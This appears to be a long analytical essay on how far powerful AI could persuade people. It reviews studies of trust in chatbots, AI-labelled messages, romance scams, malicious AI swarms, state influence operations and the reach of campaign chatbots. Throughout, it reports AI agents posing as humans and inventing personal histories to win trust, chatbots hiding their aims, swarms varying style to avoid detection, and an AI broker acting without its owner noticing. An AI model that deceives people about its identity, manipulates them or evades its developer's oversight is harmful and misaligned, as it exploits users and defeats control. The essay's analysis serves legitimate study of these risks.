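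*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on future AI systems, draws on this difference. It describes a hypothetical AI that could influence a person's allies as well as the person, and shape nearly all the information they saw. Because people often adopt the beliefs of trusted or clever people around them, the essay argues that the truth probably wouldn't reliably win. This is speculation about systems with far more control over people's surroundings than any campaign has. Much of the persuasion would also come from control over what people see rather than skill in argument, and intelligence alone doesn't provide that control.

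In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks with a biased chatbot had almost no effect, perhaps because its users still had friends, newspapers and their own experience to set against it. Long contact alone may therefore not be enough to persuade people. Minimal effects reflect the kinds of persuasion people have tried so far more than a fixed limit on human beings. But anyone who expects a machine to do much better has to explain how it would hold people's attention and why they would believe it over everyone else they hear from.

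## Trust without a body, a reputation or a shared history

Changing someone's mind in a 14-minute chat is very different from getting them to stake their savings on your word. Skeptics argue that people reserve that kind of trust for someone they can meet, who has been through hard times with them, whom others can vouch for and who has something to lose. An AI starts with none of these qualities, however intelligent it is. But it can borrow or imitate some of them, and people often seem to trust it without the others.

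### Costly signals

Suppose Ana's business partner asks her to put £30,000 into their struggling firm. She agrees, partly because he has just put in £40,000 of his own, which he would lose if he ran off with hers. Their suppliers say he has always paid them. He and Ana worked unpaid through a bad winter three years ago, and she knows where he lives.

Economists and biologists call this kind of evidence a *costly signal*, because a dishonest person would lose too much by faking it. If the partner stole Ana's £30,000, he would end up £10,000 worse off. A promise is much weaker evidence, because neither an honest partner nor a thief loses anything by making one.

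Ana's other reasons work in a similar way. A supplier who vouches for a crook damages his own reputation. Months of unpaid work would be a heavy burden for a thief, who would have to repeat them for every victim. And a partner who meets her in person is easier to find and punish.

A friend who answers a message at three in the morning shows that she cares, because she gives up sleep to do it. An AI gives up almost nothing by answering, so its reply is much weaker evidence that it cares. More intelligence doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, since people have reason to be wary of a speaker who could fake almost anything.

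Costly signals can also mislead. Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest investment frauds in history, had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and some of his victims were his friends.

A century ago, the sociologist Max Weber argued that charisma depends on how followers regard a leader, and that a leader who stops bringing them success will probably lose their devotion. If he was right, the argument that charisma comes from the leader's brain is incomplete, because charisma also depends on the followers' brains. A machine could still be charismatic, since people have revered oracles and relics and could decide that a machine is extraordinary too.

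"Trust" here can mean *reliance*, which is using someone's help or information, or *affection*, which is caring about them. You can rely on a bank's app without liking it, or love your brother without lending him money. Trust can also mean being willing to take a serious risk for someone. This kind is harder to win, and the skeptics' objection is mostly about it.

### A body

Asking for a favour in person helps a lot. In 2017 the psychologists Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns reported an experiment in which people asked strangers to fill in a survey, using the same script by email or face to face. Asking face to face worked 34 times as well. Refusing someone to their face is awkward, and an email from a stranger looks like spam and is easy to ignore.

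A face seems to matter much less for arguments than for requests. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched a video than if they read a transcript, but the video changed their attitudes only slightly more. An AI that only types is therefore probably at a bigger disadvantage when it asks for something than when it argues. Developers can give it a voice and a face, but not a body that someone could hurt or imprison.

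People sometimes trust someone they have never met, even when the stakes are high. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend strangers by text for weeks or months and then talk them into fake investments. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

These criminals aren't necessarily gifted persuaders. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and found that low-level workers, many of them victims of human trafficking, do most of the trust-building from scripts. The gangs contact huge numbers of people and drop anyone who seems unpromising, so their success doesn't show that most people would trust a stranger this far. But it does show that someone with ordinary social skill can win some people's deep trust without being physically present.

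### A reputation

People can trust an AI because of its developer's reputation. Customers can leave the company or sue it, so it has something to lose even if the model doesn't. People trust bank clerks they have never met for much the same reason. But this protects users only as long as the company controls what its model does, because a model that manipulated people against the company's wishes would be risking the company's reputation rather than its own.

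An AI can also build a record of useful answers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice.

Trust of this kind may make people easier to persuade. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that the people whose opinions shifted most in repeated conversations with AI tended to trust language models more. They were also more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking hard. This is only a correlation, and many people's convictions changed little.

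A good record is weaker evidence about an AI than about a person. A mechanic who has been honest for ten years has turned down many chances to overcharge. An AI that planned to deceive someone once, on something important, could give good answers until then and lose almost nothing by doing so. Its developer may also replace the model at any time, and the new version may behave differently under the same name.

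An AI's record can also count against it, as Claude's did in the quiz experiment, but only if people can tell when its answers are wrong.

### A shared history

Many assistants can now draw on earlier conversations, so if a user mentions her mother's operation in March, the assistant may ask about it in April. This provides one thing friends get from a shared history, knowledge of each other. Friends also show commitment through sacrifices, such as spending hours in a hospital waiting room, which an assistant can't do by remembering a conversation.

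Many people want the relationship anyway. In Gallup's survey, 33% had used AI as a companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life. More than a third said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Perhaps this is partly because a chatbot is outside their social circle, so it won't gossip about them to people they know and they won't have to face it in person afterwards.

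People can use an AI companion without being devoted to it. Gault reports that young people in most countries were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had company besides AI. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show which came first.

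Some users become very attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI gave the old model back to paying customers within days. When it withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, users protested again. The company said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but that is still a lot of people when ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The protesters knew they were dealing with a machine, so some people can clearly feel affection without a human partner. However, complaining to a company is easy, so the protests don't show how much anyone would risk for the model.

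### Empathy labelled as AI

People usually think that AI can't feel or care. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that feeling and caring make support from other people effective, but that the evidence is mixed on whether support from AI works as well.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard* that AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard once they learned that a reply came from AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary of the study, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both had accurate labels.

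*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) describes nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human. People rated the "human" replies as more empathetic, though less so if they suspected that the writer had used AI to edit them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot at once. We would expect these results if readers value the time and effort that went into a reply as well as its words.

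In four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues, described in *The AI Empathy Paradox*, people who could choose picked a human over ChatGPT 57–62% of the time, although they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic. They still chose ChatGPT about four times in ten, knowing it was an AI. This share may grow as people get used to AI, since participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments became keener on AI after chatting with it.

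### Arguments labelled as AI

Labels that name AI as the author have much less effect on persuasion. Some early studies found a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. But such ratings don't show whether the arguments changed people's minds.

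In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy and said that it came from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average. Those labelled as AI-written shifted it by 1.0 point less than those labelled as human-written, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −2.9 to +0.8). Nearly everyone told that AI had written the message believed the label. Gallegos and colleagues picked topics on which few people had firm views, so the results may not hold for more divisive ones.

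Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy. The experiment took place in July 2026, a few days before a European Union rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves took effect. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw both the label and the researchers' instructions to the bot, which included the side to argue for and an order to hide its aim.

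| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label added almost no information, because 98–99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Learning what the chatbot was trying to do cut its effect by about half, much as Orchinik and Rand's warning did. People who saw the chatbot's instructions also argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. An organisation that uses AI to persuade people can therefore damage its own reputation if they find out how the AI was told to persuade them.

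Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less. The banner didn't detectably change how sure they were that they were right, or how willing they were to apologise.

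Everyone in this experiment talked to the flattering AI, so we can't tell from it how much the flattery influenced them. But the warning also didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may come from these feelings. It is probably also easier to discount an argument for a policy you dislike than a compliment you want to believe.

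### Arguing less with a machine

Being seen as an AI can even help a persuader. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

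Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying to change a machine's, because they consider its opinions fixed. Arguing back makes people harder to persuade because they come up with more reasons for what they already think. For example, someone who defends evening exercise by saying it relieves stress reminds herself why she prefers it.

When the researchers tested this, AI's advantage shrank if they told people that the AI could be persuaded or asked them to try to persuade it. AI had no such advantage when people received a message they couldn't answer.

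Other researchers haven't always found this advantage. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment in which conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. The topics may explain the difference. Anyone can think of a reason to exercise in the evening, but a conspiracy believer facing detailed evidence may have few good replies, so holding them back would matter less.

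These results weaken the objection for short conversations. Many people believe that an AI has no stake in the outcome and can't change its mind, and this can make them listen more. That belief may not help when the AI asks them to do something risky, because then they have to worry about whose interests it serves.

### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues compared a human and an AI at building trust over several days. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and asked them to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners claimed to be human, but one was an AI agent that ran mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both tried to win the volunteer's trust through friendly, platonic conversation. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

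Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more overall (*p* = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. The AI had a clear lead on emotional trust and felt connection, and one participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Its lead on reliability could have been due to chance.

When the partners asked participants to install an app, 46% installed the AI's and 18% installed the human's. With 22 people, that is only about ten installs against four. The apps also differed, as the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game.

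The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal jobs. A real scammer has months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. The participants also had to keep talking for the whole week, whereas outside a study many would never have answered the first message. Even so, an AI from early 2025 did strikingly well at something people usually consider deeply human.

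But the AI's false identity helped it. Participants thought they were getting to know a person with a job, a family and a favourite food, so they could take its attention as a sign that someone was giving up time for them. The AI accounts in the Reddit test gained credibility in a similar way, by inventing painful experiences. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can fake a shared history for a week, but not how much people would trust the same AI if they knew what it was.

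### Taking a risk for an AI

Researchers have measured reliance best. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom said they used AI most often for productivity. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

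This suggests a way for an AI to gain influence without being especially charming. People get to know each other partly by asking for small favours. Someone who takes every small problem to a chatbot asks other people for fewer favours, and may have fewer friends to consult when the chatbot gives bad advice. However, this study found only small effects and didn't test whether heavy users are easier to persuade. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of using a chatbot with a hidden agenda hardly changed people's political views.

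Ratings of AI companions and the protests over GPT-4o also provide some evidence about affection, but there is almost none about whether people would trust an AI enough to take a serious risk. In experiments, people have given an AI part of a £1 bonus or installed a harmless app at its request. Victims of romance scams risked far more, but they believed they were dealing with a human. No ethics board would approve an experiment to test whether a chatbot could talk people out of their savings.

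Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that criminal gangs already use language models to befriend victims, but leave the job of getting large sums of money to their most experienced people. The gangs don't seem confident that a model could do that job, though this may partly be caution, since one mistake at that stage can waste weeks of work.

A few people have taken real risks for an AI they knew to be a machine. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that its language model LaMDA was sentient. He tried to find it a lawyer and went public with his claims, and Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. LaMDA was far less capable than the models of 2026, and many other people at Google had used it. Lemoine's devotion probably came more from what he saw in the model than from any great skill it had, much as Weber would have expected.

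## Influence through many conversations at once

Even an AI with ordinary social skill could have more influence than any human if it talked to enough people. A politician can hold one conversation at a time, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model, none of which gets tired or bored. The professional canvassers who lost to AI had each held about 10,000 conversations over their careers. Based on CBS News' account of what campaign chatbots can do, one system could hold that many within days.

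### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, another reading-group guide to his book, summarises:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. More minds or better organisation can improve it.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

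Talking to many people at once is a collective advantage, which helps most when a task splits into parts. Texting a million voters splits almost perfectly, because no conversation has to wait for another. Persuading one guard to open a door hardly splits, because even if a thousand copies of an AI discuss what to say to him, he can only read one message at a time. An AI could therefore be far better than any human at influencing an electorate without being better at influencing a particular person.

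### Learning from every conversation

A canvasser who finds a good answer to a question about taxes may tell a few colleagues, while a developer can give that answer to every copy of a model. The copies don't automatically learn from one another, but someone can collect their conversations and use them to change the instructions or train the next version. NPR reports that campaigns already use information their bots gather from voters to shape later messages.

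Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that networks of AI agents may run millions of small tests and spread the winning messages at machine speed. Large numbers of conversations help with noisy feedback. A margin of error of one percentage point requires 19,000 people per message, so a million completed conversations could test about 52 messages. If the true effects varied as much as those of the 2020 downballot advertisements, the winning message would be about 0.9 points better than the average message, compared with an average effect of only 1.2 points for the advertisements in those races.

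But if a campaign texts a million people and 1.7% reply, it gets only 17,000 conversations, too few to compare even two messages this precisely. Likes and replies are easier to collect than votes, but a message can get many replies by annoying people.

### The reach formula

The rough calculation for the midterm campaign texts left out the number of people reached. Including it gives a campaign's total effect:

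total shift = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

With the same reply rate, and the AI's effects in the contest with human experts, texting a million voters would produce:

| | Straight afterwards | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Voters who reply | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Average shift among those who reply | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
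| Average shift among all the voters texted | 0.22 pp | 0.03 pp |

Added together, the immediate shifts equal about 2,200 people moving from 0 to 100 on an attitude scale. This isn't the same as 2,200 changed votes, because many people can move a few points without changing how they vote.

Even these small figures are probably too high. They depend on everyone who replies having a full conversation, although some may only tell the campaign to stop texting. They also depend on voters being as easy to persuade as paid volunteers, and on a chatbot shifting support for a candidate as much as it shifts opinions on a policy.

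The formula also suggests that a more intelligent campaign chatbot would have more to gain from getting people to talk than from arguing better once they do. The share who engage could in principle rise 59-fold, from 1.7% to 100%. Making the whole effect last would multiply the result by about seven, and the 100-point scale limits any increase in the effect per conversation to less than eightfold.

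### An assistant with a billion users

A popular assistant doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversations. Suppose a billion people use one, and it shifts a net 1% of them toward some view. That would be ten million people, although hardly any user would notice a difference among their friends.

This assumes that the subject comes up with everyone, that the effect lasts, and that the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. The last assumption makes the case unusual. A million barbers may also influence their customers' politics, but they disagree with one another, so much of their influence cancels out. Copies of one model could all lean the same way, even if nobody intended it.

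The figure of one person in 100 is similar to the result of the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion, but that result probably can't be distinguished from zero. The estimate was 0.034 standard deviations, from 3,160 people in three groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be about 0.085 before adjusting for people's initial views. Those views would have to explain about 84% of the variation in final views to bring the margin below 0.034. If they explained 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 2.6 people in 100. Among a billion users, that could mean anything from no effect to more than 20 million changed minds.

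Many users may also never bring up politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week. If each question came from a different person and one person in 100 changed their mind, that would be 6,500 people a week, or about 340,000 a year. The estimate may leave out conversations where politics comes up indirectly, but it suggests the total could be far below ten million.

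### The cost of persuading one person

In a 2025 study of chatbots and democracy, Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot and estimated what each would cost a campaign. Five weeks after the experiment, about one person in 20 still held the promoted view on immigration because of the treatment, so persuading one person costs about 20 times as much as holding one conversation.

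| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, with no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation. Nearly all the remaining money went to recruiting participants, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce the total cost of persuading someone. A more persuasive model would reduce it, and the models in this study, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

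The comparison with advertisements depends on an assumption that favors chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used 1% for the advertisements but assumed that the chatbots would keep their whole effect. If both kept 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded and a chatbot between $340 and $530. The 14% figure may be too low for chatbots, since someone who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. Still, the study doesn't establish that AI is the cheaper method.

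Chatbots would also run out of willing listeners. Chen and colleagues estimate that talking to every American on Prolific would win over about 5,500 people. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would win over about 57,000, if people kept responding at the same rate.

### Swarms

The reach formula treats every conversation as separate, but people also judge an opinion by how many others seem to share it. Suppose a woman asks an online forum whether a medicine is safe, and twelve members from different towns describe bad reactions. She would reasonably take this more seriously than one report, but if the same program wrote all twelve, she has only one claim repeated twelve times, and it may be false.

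Schroeder and colleagues call a system that could do this a malicious AI *swarm*. Its agents keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to how people respond. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. They can stay in a community for months before trying to influence it, which gives them time to build some of the shared history that strangers lack.

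A swarm might influence people through other AI systems too. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training language models. If this works, a propagandist could reach an assistant's users without talking to them.

For comparison, Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's human-run Twitter campaign of 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI would remove the labour costs that limited such campaigns. But if most posts still reached the same few people, writing more wouldn't necessarily help.

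*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, finds that the components of such swarms are emerging, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

### Influence operations so far

OpenAI bans groups that use ChatGPT for covert propaganda and rates their impact on the Breakout Scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains that the scale runs from 1, for activity that stays within one platform or community, to 6, for a campaign that triggers a policy response or violence. None of the first five operations scored above 2. A year later, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI hadn't generally brought such operations more engagement, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

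Most of the 2026 cases were also unimpressive. CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for two campaigns that OpenAI linked to China, one of which tried to exploit anger about data centres. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed think tank. Their posts typically got few views, and OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

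Two operations exposed in October did better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings:

| Activity | Breakout category |
|---|---|
| Iranian social media comments | 2 |
| Iranian articles under invented journalists' names | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America, with a front research centre | 5 |

The Iranian case is close to a natural experiment, because the same operators used the same chatbot for both comments and articles. Their comments drew little engagement, but they placed almost 100 articles in real publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles could benefit from the attention and trust that the publications had already earned.

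The Russian campaign was the first that OpenAI had rated as high as 5, but persuasive AI contributed little to it. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know who they were working for. They also claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake email in the name of the local education authority, and matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

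Tadepalli calls AI influence operations "hilariously ineffective", citing OpenAI's first report. That is too strong given the October ratings, although they measure how far a story spread, not how many people believed it. OpenAI's record also covers only operations that used its models and got caught. A more careful propagandist could run an open-weight model privately, where OpenAI couldn't detect it.

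### Influence as deal-making

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. A persuader who can offer only their own help will soon run out of deals to propose, but one who knows what many people want can arrange deals among them and take a share of the benefit, as a financial market maker profits by trading with both buyers and sellers.

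Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Senate Democrats in the 1950s. The job carried little formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradeable. Suppose senator A wants B's seat, B wants C's and C wants A's. No two of them can make a swap that suits both, but someone who knows what all three want can satisfy everyone, and all three will owe him a favour. Johnson traded votes, campaign money and local projects in a similar way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, so his power didn't depend on charm.

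An AI could look for deals among far more people than Johnson could. The 96 senators of his day formed 4,560 pairs, while a million users form about 500 billion. Most pairs have nothing to trade, but an AI can search for the few that do. AI already has some of the necessary skill, since two copies of GPT-5 found more of the available value in a job negotiation than pairs of business students did. Finding a good deal is largely a matter of search and planning, so general intelligence can bring influence this way without much social skill.

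It would be harder for an AI to hold Johnson's position. Hospitals use software to arrange kidney exchanges, in which donors who can't give to their own relatives give to one another's. The software finds combinations that people would miss, but nobody owes it a favour. Johnson's position also let him reward or punish senators later. When he became vice president in 1961, he kept his skills but lost most of his power over the Senate.

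An AI broker would need people to tell it what they wanted and to trust it not to pass this on to the other side. It would also need a way to enforce their promises. A company that ran a popular assistant could provide both the trust and the enforcement, but the company would normally collect the broker's share, as online marketplaces do. An AI pursuing its own aims would have to take that share without its owner noticing or objecting.

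If an AI did get into this position, epistemic vigilance would give people little protection, because the AI's offers would be good. Binder points out that each person might prefer a less powerful AI, yet would lose a lot by refusing a deal and hardly slow the AI down. Competing AIs might limit its power by offering better terms, but he thinks a small lead could grow, since a broker with more money and information can find better deals.

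### What limits scale

People have limited attention, so one persuader's messages can reduce the attention others get. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* says many voters already tune out political texts because they get so many. If every campaign sends twice as many messages and the reply rate halves, no campaign has more conversations than before.

Rivals can also use the same technology. If one chatbot moves a voter two points left and another moves her two points right, she ends up where she started. This canceling out protects people only when the rival chatbots are about equally persuasive and reach the same voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that political contests could instead depend on who has access to the most powerful systems.

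Talking to more people also raises the chance of getting caught. Suppose each manipulative conversation has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing the whole scheme. A con artist with 100 victims has a 0.1% chance of exposure, while an AI that talks to a million people is almost certain to be found out. Investigators can also compare conversations and look for patterns too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their style and timing to avoid this, so detection may make a campaign harder to run without preventing it. A very slight bias would be harder to spot in any one conversation, but researchers could look for it by asking a public assistant the same questions thousands of times.

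Finally, someone else usually controls the channel. Phone companies can block texts, social networks can delete accounts, and OpenAI discovered the supposed think tank's wider operation by investigating posts written with its own chatbot. Platforms don't always have a good incentive to act, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. An assistant with a billion users would face fewer obstacles, but its developer can read its instructions, retrain it or switch it off. As long as the developer can tell what the assistant is doing, the developer holds most of the power to influence those users.
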